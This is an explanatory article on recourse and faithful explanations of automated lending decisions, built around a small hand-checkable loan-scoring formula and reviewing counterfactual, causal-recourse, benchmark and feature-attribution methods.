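# Recourse explanations and faithful explanations of automated decisions

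## What a person refused by a model can be told

Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. A person who is refused can reasonably ask for an explanation, which can be of two kinds. A recourse explanation is advice about what she could change so that a later application succeeds. A faithful explanation is an accurate account of how the model made the decision. An organisation can give good advice and a poor account of the decision in the same letter, or the reverse.

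The *decision subject* is the person the decision concerns, and the *decision-maker* is the organisation that runs the model and is responsible for its decisions. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) starts with a software engineer whose bank has turned down her mortgage application. She asks why the bank refused her and what she can do to get the loan in the future. In the thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a homeowner called Mario, who wants money for a renovation, asks nearly the same two questions.

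### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender scores every applicant with this formula:

score = 2 × income − debt − 4 × R

Income and debt are in units of €10,000. R is 1 for an applicant near retirement age and 0 for everyone else. The lender approves applicants who score 5 or more. Real credit models have many more inputs and often no simple formula, but readers can check every claim about this one by hand.

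The score estimates whether an applicant will repay, which the lender cannot know in advance. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes a lender as having only measured inputs that correlate with repayment, and so having to act on an estimate. The lender then picks a threshold. A low threshold lets in more people who will default, and a high one shuts out more people who would have repaid. The threshold of 5 is therefore the lender's choice about which mistakes to accept, and another lender with the same formula might choose 4.

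The applicant in this example earns €40,000, owes €20,000 and is near retirement age. Her score is 8 − 2 − 4 = 2, three points short, so the lender refuses her. The table shows what would have happened if her inputs had been different.

| What is different | Income | Debt | R | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (her actual application) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Refused |
| Income higher by €15,000 | 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Approved |
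| Debt paid off in full | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Refused |
| Debt paid off and income higher by €5,000 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Approved |
| Not near retirement age | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | Approved |

The applicant would be approved if she earned €15,000 more, or if she were not near retirement. Only the first is advice, because she cannot become younger. But that advice leaves out the largest penalty in her score. Being near retirement took off 4 points, while her debt took off 2. A younger applicant with the same income and debt would score 6 and get the loan. The refused applicant could follow the advice without learning that being near retirement lowered her score as much as earning €20,000 less would have.

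Many people would try paying off their debt first, but the row about debt shows that this brings her only to 4, so she would still be refused. Researchers say a recommended change has *validity* if it flips the decision, and "pay off your debt" lacks validity here.

### Three aims for one kind of statement

The statements about income and about retirement age are both *counterfactual explanations*, meaning statements that the output would have been different if certain inputs had been different. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued for giving them to decision subjects. Their example is a person who is refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. Counterfactuals are practical because they concern only the outside facts on which the decision depended, whereas the internal state of a modern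 model can have millions of variables, which nobody can usefully convey to a layperson. A lender can find a counterfactual by searching over altered inputs, without interpreting the model's internals.

Wachter and her co-authors proposed that an explanation should help the person subject to a decision understand why it was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a different result in future under the current model. They argued that counterfactuals help with all three aims.

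The income statement serves the last of these aims well. It also helps somewhat with contestation. If the lender recorded her income as €40,000 and she earns €55,000, she now knows which record to dispute. (Wachter and colleagues give a similar example.) But it adds little to her understanding of the decision, because she learns that income mattered and how much more would have been enough, but not that age also mattered.

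Wachter and colleagues recognized this problem. They wrote that if a counterfactual involves changing a person's race, then the treatment of that person depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race played no part, because any one counterfactual covers only some of the facts on which a decision depends. So a letter about income is no evidence that the lender ignored age. They proposed offering several diverse counterfactuals instead of the single closest one, which works here only if the lender sends the retirement counterfactual.

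Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve as both advice and grounds for contesting a decision. Advice has to be about inputs a person can change, but the inputs that a decision-maker may not lawfully or fairly use tend to be ones she cannot easily change, such as race, gender or age. Telling a job applicant that she would have got an interview if she were three years younger may be just what she needs for a complaint, but it gives her nothing she can change. The argument seems right for complaints about a forbidden input but is weaker for complaints about wrong data, where a counterfactual about income can serve both purposes. Huang and Grote fairly point out that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find data errors, but using them is still better than having no check.

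### Advice for next time, grounds for challenging last time

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model by changing *actionable* inputs, such as income but not age or marital status. Some inputs can change in only one direction, as when a person earns a doctorate. A recourse explanation is therefore a counterfactual restricted to changes the person can make, offered as advice for a future application. Because the definition assumes a fixed model, the advice may no longer work if a lender revises its formula before the person reapplies.

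Recourse in this sense may not exist. If the applicant's salary will not rise before she retires, the best she can do is clear her debt, and that leaves her at 4. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives an invented example with two yes-or-no inputs, being 60 or over and having savings of at least $60,000. Among people with such savings, 30 of 40 younger people repaid, against 10 of 40 older people. The most accurate model therefore refuses everyone aged 60 or over, and an older applicant who builds up her savings is still refused. The paper also reports a simple model trained on records of 5,842 consumers from the credit-scoring company FICO. Of the people that model turned down, 22.2% had no permitted change that would have brought approval. The paper calls this a best-case estimate, since only plainly impossible changes were ruled out.

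Even when some change would reverse the refusal, a person can know the target without knowing how to reach it. Karimi and colleagues distinguish the profile that would have received the loan from the actions that would have given the person that profile. "An income of €55,000" is a profile. For someone near retirement, it means a rise of more than a third, and the ways of getting one, such as a second job or a new employer, may alter other things the lender measures. Predicting those side effects requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which the scoring formula does not provide.

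*Contestation* means demanding that a past decision be reviewed or revoked because it was wrong or unlawful. Huang and Grote describe recourse as forward-looking and contestation as backward-looking. They use these terms to refer to when the decision a person wants to change is made, and they note that she may need information about both the past and the future for either purpose.

The more important difference between recourse and contestation is probably what each assumes about the decision. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a person seeking recourse accepts that the lender judged her correctly. She would not have repaid, and the advice is supposed to change both that fact and the decision. A person who contests the decision believes that she would have repaid and that the lender misjudged her. Huang and Grote therefore describe recourse as cooperative and contestation as adversarial.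 In the loan example, an applicant who earns another €15,000 has in effect accepted the retirement penalty and agreed to offset it, though she might have preferred to contest it if she had known about it.

Knowing the reason for a refusal is also not enough to challenge it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes an applicant whose lender cites "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". The lender has met its duty to explain, but information passes only from the lender to the applicant. To contest the refusal, she would need to be able to probe the decision herself.

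### Faithfulness is about the model

The definitions of recourse and contestation both refer to something a person wants to do, whereas faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrasts it with *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Here, an explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the model's output, at a stated level of detail. An explanation can be faithful even if the decision subject can't act on it or the decision is unfair, and a faithful explanation of an unlawful refusal would include the unlawful part.

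Take three things the lender might write to the applicant:

- "The main reason was your debt." This is plausible, since everyone expects lenders to dislike debt. It is also false: retirement age cost her twice as many points.
- "Your income added 8 points, your debt took off 2 and your age took off 4, which left you at 2 when you needed 5." This is faithful, and about as detailed as the model allows. A list of this kind, with a number for how much each input contributed to the output, is a *feature attribution*.
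- "With €15,000 more income you would have been approved." This is harder to classify.

The last statement correctly describes how the decision would respond to a different income, but as an account of how she came to score 2, it omits the term behind two thirds of the points she lost. The definition includes the words "at a stated level of detail" for cases like this one. Much confusion comes from using a statement that is correct at one level to answer a question at another. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Mario asks which factors led to his rejection and gets a counterfactual about his income. Ustun and colleagues say directly that the actions their own method finds do not reflect the principal reasons for the prediction.

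Jacovi and Goldberg worry mainly about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. If it doesn't, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out. The loan formula avoids this loss only because it is small enough for the lender to print in full on the letter. For large models, researchers have to use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

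### What lenders, applicants and regulators each want

The information an applicant wants depends on what she plans to do. If she plans to reapply, she wants to know the easiest change that would get her accepted, and she may not care how the model produced her score. If she suspects that her age counted against her, she wants to see the row of the table where R is 0. But she may be unable to choose between reapplying and complaining until she has seen both pieces of information.

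A lender wants its loans repaid and wants to spend little on explaining its refusals. Wachter and colleagues list its reasons for saying little: trade secrets, the privacy of other people in its data, and the risk that applicants will game the system by changing an input so that the prediction improves but their ability to repay does not. The worry about gaming is legitimate, since an applicant who knew exactly how debt entered the formula could move some of it to a relative for the week of the application. But lenders also have a less creditable motive. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that decision-makers have little incentive to give people evidence against their own decisions, and Huang and Grote mention the liability that could follow. A sentence of advice about income suits a lender because it costs almost nothing to produce, reveals only one fact about the model, and is useful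 enough that the applicant may not ask for more.

A regulator has to consider everyone the model scores and ask whether it is defensible to use the model at all. Huang and Grote call this *justification*, and say that developers and decision-makers have to show it and that no single applicant can be expected to check it. In the United States, lenders must send notices to people they refuse. According to Cheon and colleagues, these notices are meant to reveal the influence of protected characteristics, expose wrong information, and show people how to succeed next time. The €15,000 letter serves the last purpose, but it helps expose wrong information only if the income figure is wrong, and it doesn't reveal any influence of protected characteristics.

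A regulator could collect such a letter from every applicant near retirement age and find that every letter mentions income but none mentions age. Better letters would help, but Wachter and colleagues themselves thought large-scale statistical analysis was a better tool for detecting systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions. With the lender's full records, a regulator could compare applicants with the same income and debt who differ only in R.

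## How recourse explanations are computed

Anyone can work out the €15,000 in the loan example by hand, but most real models are too complicated for that, so a lender uses a computer to search for input changes that would lead the model to approve the application. The main methods differ in which changes they allow and in what they assume happens to the other inputs when one changes.

### The nearest approved profile

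Wachter and colleagues treat the search as a minimisation problem. Let x be the applicant's real inputs, x′ an altered version of them, f(x′) the score the model gives to that version, and y′ the score she needs. The counterfactual is the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the altered profile's score is from the target, and d(x, x′) measures how far the altered profile is from the applicant's actual one. The weight λ sets how much missing the target counts relative to the size of the change. In practice the computer starts with a low λ, finds the best x′, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

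In the loan example, €10,000 of income or of debt counts as one unit of distance, and age is held fixed. With λ = 1, the best answer is an income rise of €13,750, which gives a score of 4.75, and the lender would still refuse. With λ = 10, it is €14,875, which gives a score of 4.975. As λ grows, the answer approaches €15,000 from below, so a lender using this method should aim slightly above its threshold, or its advice will fall a few euros short. Debt stays the same throughout because a unit of debt affects the score only half as much as a unit of income.

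Developers train a model by adjusting its internal weights while the data stay fixed. The same software can run this search, which keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the inputs. The search can settle on an answer that is better only than very similar ones, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points. The different answers can also serve as a diverse set of counterfactuals. They note that researchers had already used the same technique to fool image classifiers with changes too small for people to see. Those altered images seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images. Counterfactuals in loan letters could have the same problem, so x′ has to describe a person who could exist as well as one close to the applicant.

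Much depends on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues suggest this one as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person lies from the median on input k. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when people vary widely on that input. Adding up absolute differences rather than squared ones tends to put the whole change into one or two inputs, which makes the letter shorter.

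They tested several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For each of five students, they looked for changes that would produce an average prediction. Under an unscaled squared distance, a student with a grade average of 2.7 needed one of 8.4, which is impossible. Grades cover a narrow numerical range, so even an absurd change in them added little to the distance compared with a change in exam scores. With the distance above, the explanation left the same student's grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

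The choice of distance can change the advice for the same model and applicant, even when every option is possible. Suppose debts vary four times as widely as incomes among the lender's applicants. Gaining a point by paying off debt then takes half as much distance as gaining it by earning more. With no lower limit on debt, the advice would be to pay off €30,000, although the applicant owes only €20,000. If the lender stops debt from going below zero, the nearest approved profile has no debt and €5,000 more income.

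Yes-or-no inputs also cause problems. If most applicants are not near retirement, the median absolute deviation of R is zero, so the formula divides by zero and the lender has to pick a scale by hand. A search that treats R as an ordinary number could also return R = 0.25, a value no applicant can have. Wachter and colleagues solved this problem for race by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. The search then changed both Black students' race to white, which exposed the network's bias but gave the students no advice they could use.

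### Permitted actions, and proof that none will work

Ustun and colleagues search over actions the person could take, and leave out the rest from the start. An action a is a list of changes, one for each input, and the problem becomes

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approved and a in A(x)

A(x) is the *action set*, the changes open to a person who starts from x. It excludes changes to age, for example, and allows only whole numbers of credit cards. The method is for linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the loan formula does. An integer-programming solver, software for optimising over discrete choices, picks one permitted change for each input. In the paper's experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second either to find the easiest action that works or to prove that none does.

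Wachter and colleagues' search can't supply such a proof, because it may miss recourse that exists. For a linear model, the proof sets every changeable input to its most favourable permitted value and checks the resulting score. If the lender assumes that the applicant can raise her income by at most €4,000, her best possible score is 8.8 − 0 − 4 = 4.8, and she has no recourse. If the limit is €5,000, she can reach exactly 5. A finding of no recourse is therefore only as reliable as the assumed limits, so Ustun and colleagues recommend setting them loosely. An auditor can then spot unrealistic demands because they require very large changes, and nobody wrongly concludes that an applicant has no recourse.

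The cost of an action is measured in percentiles. For an audit, it is the largest shift in the person's rank that the action requires on any single input. If the lowest-cost action that leads to approval has a cost of 0.25, every route to approval moves some input by at least 25 percentiles. This avoids comparing euros with years, but it assumes by default that a one-percentile shift is equally hard for every input.

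Two of their audits show how much recourse can depend on modeling choices that applicants never see. In the first, they trained several models on 30,000 people's credit records, varying a penalty that makes a model use fewer inputs. Accuracy hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39 as the penalty grew, and under the heavier penalties some people had no recourse. They traced this to an input recording whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one for recent defaults. In the second audit, they left people under 35 out of the training data, because real credit data often contain too few young adults. The median cost for young adults was then 0.66, compared with 0.14 for a model trained on everyone, though both models approved the same share of applicants.

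The solver can also produce a list of options, which Ustun and colleagues call a *flipset*. It finds the easiest action, excludes actions that change the same combination of inputs, and searches again. For the applicant near retirement, the list might include €15,000 more income, or no debt and €5,000 more income. Some options can be nonsensical. In their paper, a flipset for a 28-year-old includes having one more payment that is 60 to 89 days late, because the solver took the model's weights as given and nobody had removed that change from the action set.

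### When one change causes another

Both methods assume that changing one input leaves the others unchanged. Wachter and colleagues made this assumption knowingly, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and that the assumption is sensible when a person is checking her file for errors, since a mistake in one record need not affect another. It is less sensible for advice, because someone who earns more will usually save or spend the extra money, which can change other inputs.

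Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore search for the cheapest action and let its effects play out before the model scores the result. This requires a *structural causal model*, a set of equations saying how each variable in the world is produced by others, together with background factors that nobody measures. Suppose that half of every extra euro the loan applicant earns goes to paying off debt. One equation is enough:

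debt = u − ½ × income

Here u stands for everything else that affects her debt. The calculation has three steps.

1. *Abduction* works out the background factors from what the lender knows about her. Her income is 4 and her debt is 2, so u = 2 + 2 = 4.
2. *Action* replaces the equation for whatever she changes with its new value. She raises her income by €12,000, so income = 5.2.
3. *Prediction* recalculates everything downstream. Her debt becomes 4 − 2.6 = 1.4, and her score is 10.4 − 1.4 − 4 = 5.

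So €12,000 is enough, €3,000 less than the €15,000 stated in the letter. If she instead took on 50 cents of new debt for every extra euro, say by moving to a bigger flat, €15,000 would bring her only to 4.25, and the lender would refuse her again. She would need €20,000.

Setting aside some rare exceptions, Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, the gap between a person's profile and the nearest approved profile can safely be used as a list of actions only if the inputs she changes have no effects on other inputs. They also separate inputs that cannot change from inputs that a person cannot change directly. A person cannot set her own credit score, for example, but it changes when she pays her bills. This distinction weakens the previous method's proofs that a person has no recourse. If the applicant can earn at most €12,000 more and the lender lists her debt as something she cannot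 act on, the solver finds a best score of 4.4 and reports that she has no recourse. But her debt would fall as her income rose, and she would get the loan.

Karimi and colleagues tested how much this matters on German credit records, using causal equations they had estimated by linear regression. Their method advised one 32-year-old man to wait a year and ask for $800 less credit, while the nearest counterfactual had him wait six years. Across 50 refused people, advice that ignored causes required on average 39% more effort than theirs for one kind of model and 65% more for another. Nobody followed the advice, so these figures come from the fitted equations and show how much effort causal advice saves if those equations are right.

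Karimi and colleagues surveyed more than 50 methods and found that the vast majority compute a profile that would be approved but not how the person could reach it.

### What a lender cannot learn from its records

A lender needs the equations to give causal advice, and more data will not always supply them. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) shows this with two imaginary worlds. In both, people need a score of 1, and anyone who has not yet acted scores u, a hidden trait that follows a bell curve centered on zero. Acting changes the score to 1 + u in one world and to 1 − u in the other.

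A person who scores 0.5 before acting would reach 1.5 in the first world and be approved, but would stay at 0.5 in the second. Yet because the bell curve is symmetric, 1 + u and 1 − u have the same distribution across the population. Researchers cannot tell the two worlds apart with surveys or a randomised trial, because no one observes the same person both with and without the action. The loan calculation avoided this problem by assuming that u adds the same amount to the applicant's debt whatever she earns. Karimi and colleagues make the same kind of assumption, which is often reasonable, but a lender cannot confirm it from its files.

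Plečko and colleagues also question whether a person's circumstances will be the same when they reapply. In their example, a student's exam score depends on ability, stress, sleep, and whether the student went to office hours. Going to office hours adds one point, and the pass mark is 1. A student who skipped office hours scored 0. Abduction, action and prediction give a score of exactly 1 for a second attempt with office hours, which implies that the student is certain to pass. But only ability carries over to the second attempt. When Plečko and colleagues allow stress and sleep to change, the chance of passing is one half. Loan applicants' circumstances also change, for example when a boiler breaks or an invoice is paid late, so it would be more honest for the lender's letter to give a probability than a guarantee.

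They set out conditions under which a lender can estimate that probability. A person's lasting traits must stay the same, and the passing circumstances must come from the same distribution as before. These conditions fail when people do better on a second attempt simply because it is their second. Even when the conditions hold, a lender cannot tell from ordinary records how closely a person's standing before the action predicts her standing afterwards. The lender can try a range of values for the strength of this relationship and see how much the estimate changes. A better option is to collect what Plečko and colleagues call *recourse data*, which are records of the same people before and after they acted. Lenders that already send out advice are well placed to do this, as long as they correct for the records covering only refused applicants.

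### What the advice assumes about a person's life

Even correct equations describe only the inputs that a lender measures. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind such advice and behind the main reasons for refusal that US law requires lenders to give.

One assumption is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. "Increase your income" could mean finding a better-paid job or waiting for a raise. If the decision model also counts length of employment, a new job raises the applicant's income but resets her length of employment to zero, so she may reach her income target and still be rejected. If she waits, both inputs increase, and a smaller raise than the explanation specified may be enough. A structural causal model can capture this difference only if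 it represents changing jobs as an action that alters both inputs at once. Karimi and colleagues left such actions to later work.

Barocas and colleagues also object to scales taken from the data. One lender's software might treat $5,000 of income as equal to a year of employment, while a competitor's uses $10,000 because its customers are different. Neither figure measures which change is easier for the applicant, and a change that is easy for one person may be very hard for another.

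The best change also depends on the applicant's other plans. If she plans to move to a job with better health insurance, she should probably not stay put just to meet a credit model's criteria. Extra income is useful for more than a loan, so it may be the better goal even when it is not the shortest route to approval. And if the letter leaves out length of employment because it doesn't need to change, she may change jobs without knowing that this could affect the decision.

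The last assumption is about the model: it stays the same until she reapplies, increasing a favorable feature never lowers the score, and there are only two outcomes. The loan formula meets the second condition, since extra income always raises the score. But a more flexible model might learn that people with two to four years in a job are good risks and people with five or more are not, and an applicant who reaches five years is then worse off. The third condition overlooks that a lender also sets an interest rate. The easiest changes that lead to approval may result in an expensive loan, while an affordable one requires quite different changes.

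A lender could correct for many of these problems if it knew enough about each applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues point out that this would mean collecting private information from people in the name of their autonomy. The alternative is to ask applicants only what they can change. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) builds this into causal recourse. Before the search starts, an applicant marks the inputs she cannot act on, and the search never recommends acting on them. She can also rank or score the others by difficulty, and the search then favors changes she finds easier.

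In experiments by Budde and colleagues, hard personal limits made the recommendations considerably less likely to flip the decision and less realistic. Rankings and scores had smaller drawbacks, but they did not stop the search from recommending the changes people liked least. The experiments also found that ignoring personal limits can hide differences between social groups in how difficult recourse is. Under a hard limit, an applicant whose income will not rise may learn that she has no recourse. This makes the software look worse, but it is more useful to her than a €15,000 target she would not reach.

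Budde and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, because a false answer only gets them unsuitable advice. That seems right if the lender uses the answers only to give advice, but otherwise an applicant might reasonably hesitate to say that her income has peaked.

### Comparing 27 methods

Researchers have usually tested their methods on data and models of their own choosing, which makes the results hard to compare. In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) put 27 methods into one framework, with four datasets and four types of model. Not every method works with every model, which leaves about 200 combinations. For each combination, they drew up to 50 people with an unfavourable prediction. They measured validity, the size of the change, the number of inputs changed, how close the new profile lies to real people in the data, and running time.

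They also checked whether their versions of the methods reproduce the original papers' claims, which earlier benchmarks had not done systematically. They first sorted the methods by whether the original code and data were available. They had both for 18 of the 27 methods and neither for Wachter and colleagues' method. A method's results may fail to reproduce even with the original code and data.

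Most methods nearly always found a change that worked on simple linear models, but neural networks were harder. On a dataset about reoffending, validity fell from 100% to 38% for the method CFVAE and from 100% to zero for LARR. The table gives results for five methods on credit data, using a neural network with 20 inputs. All five had 100% validity on the linear model.

| Method | Validity | Inputs changed (average) | Size of change | Total time (seconds) |
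|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 38 |
| CoGS | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| EMC-COLS | 100% | 2.9 | 0.52 | 116 |
| PROBE | 50% | 9.0 | 0.14 | 764 |
| ROAR | 100% | 20.0 | 1.58 | 61 |

The two methods with the smallest changes fail most often, probably because a profile that barely crosses the threshold is easy to get wrong. ROAR is designed to give advice that still works after the model changes, and its advice always worked here, but only by changing every input. Ahmed and colleagues list sex and age group among this dataset's inputs and mark both as fixed, so changing all 20 inputs suggests that nobody could have followed some of that advice. In a separate test of seven methods built to withstand such changes to the model, the share of advice that still worked under a neural network trained on newer data ranged from 34% to 100%.

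Ahmed and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall, and their results support this. Small differences between methods mean little, though, because with 50 people a validity of 70% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Their worry about speed seems overstated. The times are totals for the whole sample, so even PROBE needs only about 15 seconds per person, a short wait for advice that may take a year to follow.

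In this benchmark, a recommendation is valid if the model approves the altered profile, whether or not a person who followed the advice would end up with that profile. A method could therefore score 100% on validity while recommending €15,000 more income to an applicant whose debts would grow along with her pay. The 27 methods include neither Ustun and colleagues' solver nor Karimi and colleagues' causal method.

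## What makes an explanation faithful and how that is tested

Anyone who can run a model can check whether a recommended change is valid. Faithfulness is harder to check because there is seldom a separate record of how the model reached its output. The right test depends on which aspect of the model the explanation is meant to describe.

### Why people's opinions are no test

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. People who know how the model works would not need the explanation, and people who don't know can only judge how convincing it is. The same objection applies to scoring explanations against reasons written by human annotators. Annotators write what a sensible model ought to rely on, but if a lender's model rejects an applicant for a bad reason, a faithful explanation has to include that reason.

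Some developers attach a text generator to a model and train it on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to imitate those explanations, but the training doesn't require its sentences to match the model's calculation. If loan officers usually cite debt, a generator trained on their letters will probably cite debt too, regardless of how the model reached its decision. It is similarly doubtful whether language models explain their own outputs faithfully.

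An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so their decisions would improve even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

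People can also misread a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, distinguish the causes of a model's output from the reasons people ascribe to the model, and describe how highlighted text can faithfully show the causes and still mislead people about the reasons. An applicant who reads that her age lowered her score by 4 points may conclude that someone at the lender wanted to exclude older people. But the weight may have come from past repayment records, and the list of points is accurate in either case.

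### Four things an explanation can match

An explanation of the loan decision can be faithful to any of the four things in this table. Each row contains a true statement about the same model.

| What the explanation matches | A true statement about the loan model | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One input-output dependence | With €15,000 more income, this applicant would have got the loan. | Whether her age mattered |
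| Behaviour near one case | At her age, she gets the loan if 2 × income − debt is at least 9. | That younger applicants need only 5 |
| Behaviour overall | Any applicant gets the loan if 2 × income − debt − 4 × R is at least 5. | How the program works this out |
| Internal computation | The program looks up R and subtracts 4 points if it is 1. | Why anyone chose 4 points |

A valid counterfactual is faithful only in showing how the model's output depends on one change to the input. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) makes this point using the term *fidelity*, meaning how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. Every valid counterfactual has perfect fidelity because its output comes from the model itself. But very different counterfactuals can all be valid for the same person, so fidelity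 doesn't help choose between them.

The rule about behaviour near one case is a more surprising example. It is right for every applicant near retirement, yet it leaves out age because its threshold already includes the 4-point penalty. A lender could print it in a letter without saying anything false.

Even a complete description of a model's behaviour leaves its internal computation open. Suppose two lenders use different programs:

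- The *direct program* subtracts 4 points if the applicant is near retirement.
- The *estimating program* first estimates how many years of salary the applicant has left, using 2 years for anyone near retirement and 10 for everyone else. It then subtracts half a point for each year short of 10.

The estimating program also subtracts 4 points from anyone near retirement, since 8 missing years at half a point each make 4. For every possible applicant, the two programs produce the same score, so they share every counterfactual, and nobody could tell them apart by trying different inputs. But an applicant with a contract to work for another eight years could challenge the estimate of 2 years, while an applicant to the lender with the direct program would have no estimate to challenge.

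*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, notes that two networks can behave identically while one relies on patterns that hold generally and the other on brittle shortcuts. The difference may not show until the networks are given unfamiliar inputs.

Many tests of faithfulness do not account for this possibility. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers often assume, without stating it, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two loan programs are a counterexample. One such test counts an explanation method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions, so a method that correctly reported the salary estimate in one program and its absence in the other would fail. The test is reasonable for explanations of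 behaviour but wrong for explanations of internal computation.

Which level matters depends on the question. To find out whether age lowers applicants' scores, a regulator needs only the model's overall behaviour, and both programs give the same answer. The internal computation matters more when someone wants to dispute an intermediate step or predict what the model will do with untried inputs.

### Models simple enough to read

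The most direct way to get a faithful explanation is to use a model that people can read, such as the loan formula. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" still need checking. Their example is *attention*, the part of a language model that sets how much each word draws on the other words. Researchers used to present attention weights as a built-in explanation. Others then trained models that copied the original's outputs with different attention weights. This is weaker evidence against such explanations than it seems, because the copies may have worked differently from the original, like the two loan programs. But it does show that attention weights can't be inferred from a model's outputs.

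Other designs force a network to pass its information through a list of named concepts before it decides. A lender's network might have to estimate whether an applicant has a stable job and heavy debts, then decide from those two estimates alone. Barez and colleagues report that such networks often lose accuracy when the list omits something relevant. Newer versions recover the accuracy by letting extra information through alongside the concepts, but people can't interpret that information. The concepts would then no longer fully explain a refusal.

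The loan formula could have a similar gap. If the lender bought R from a data company that guesses people's ages from their purchases, the formula would still be easy to read, but it would explain only the last step of the decision.

### Surrogate models

When a model is too complicated to read, a lender can train a simpler one, called a *surrogate model*, to copy it. The lender then explains the surrogate. A global surrogate copies the model's decisions for all applicants. A local surrogate, such as one built with the widely used method LIME, copies them only for slightly altered versions of one applicant.

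The usual test is fidelity, the share of decisions on which the surrogate and the model agree. A surrogate can score high on this test and still rely on the wrong input. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 applicants, including whether each has a credit history longer than 30 years. For 980 of them, the answer is the same as whether they are near retirement. A surrogate that subtracts 4 points for a long credit history and ignores age will agree with the real model on at least 98% of decisions. But a letter based on this surrogate would attribute the decision to the applicant's long credit history, which the real model never uses.

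Checking the remaining 20 applicants separately would expose the mistake. Similarly, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend that researchers report for which models, tasks or kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use.

A local surrogate depends on which changes count as slight. If the lender varies the applicant's income and debt but keeps her age fixed, the best surrogate is the rule that requires 9 points, and the explanation omits age. If the lender also tries R = 0, the surrogate can reflect the penalty.

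Fidelity scores can be computed only for explanations that can make predictions by themselves. For other explanations, Jacovi and Goldberg describe *forward simulation*, in which people see an input and the explanation and predict the model's decision. Barez and colleagues propose using new inputs and measuring how much more often people predict correctly with an explanation than without one. People who had read only the €15,000 letter would probably do badly on younger applicants. Unlike a survey of opinions, this test gives a convincing but false letter a poor score. It measures only what people learn about the model's behaviour, so it could not distinguish the direct program from the estimating one.

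### Feature attributions

A feature attribution divides a score among the inputs, but the division depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Take a typical applicant with an income of €50,000, a debt of €10,000 and many years until retirement. His score is 10 − 1 − 0 = 9, which is 7 points more than hers. The calculation for each input multiplies its weight by the difference between the two applicants:

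- Income: 2 × (4 − 5) = −2
- Debt: −1 × (2 − 1) = −1
- Retirement: −4 × (1 − 0) = −4

The contributions add up to −7, the whole gap, and retirement accounts for more than half of it. Other comparisons give different numbers for the same decision.

| Comparison | Score of the comparison | Income | Debt | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on every input | 0 | +8 | −2 | −4 |
| Typical applicant | 9 | −2 | −1 | −4 |
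| Typical applicant near retirement (income 4, debt 1) | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In every row, the comparison score and the contributions add up to her actual score of 2, so the totals give no basis for preferring one row. But income is a large advantage in the first row and a disadvantage in the second, and in the last row debt is the only input that counts against her. An attribution is therefore faithful only relative to a stated comparison. If a letter omits the comparison, the applicant cannot check the attribution.

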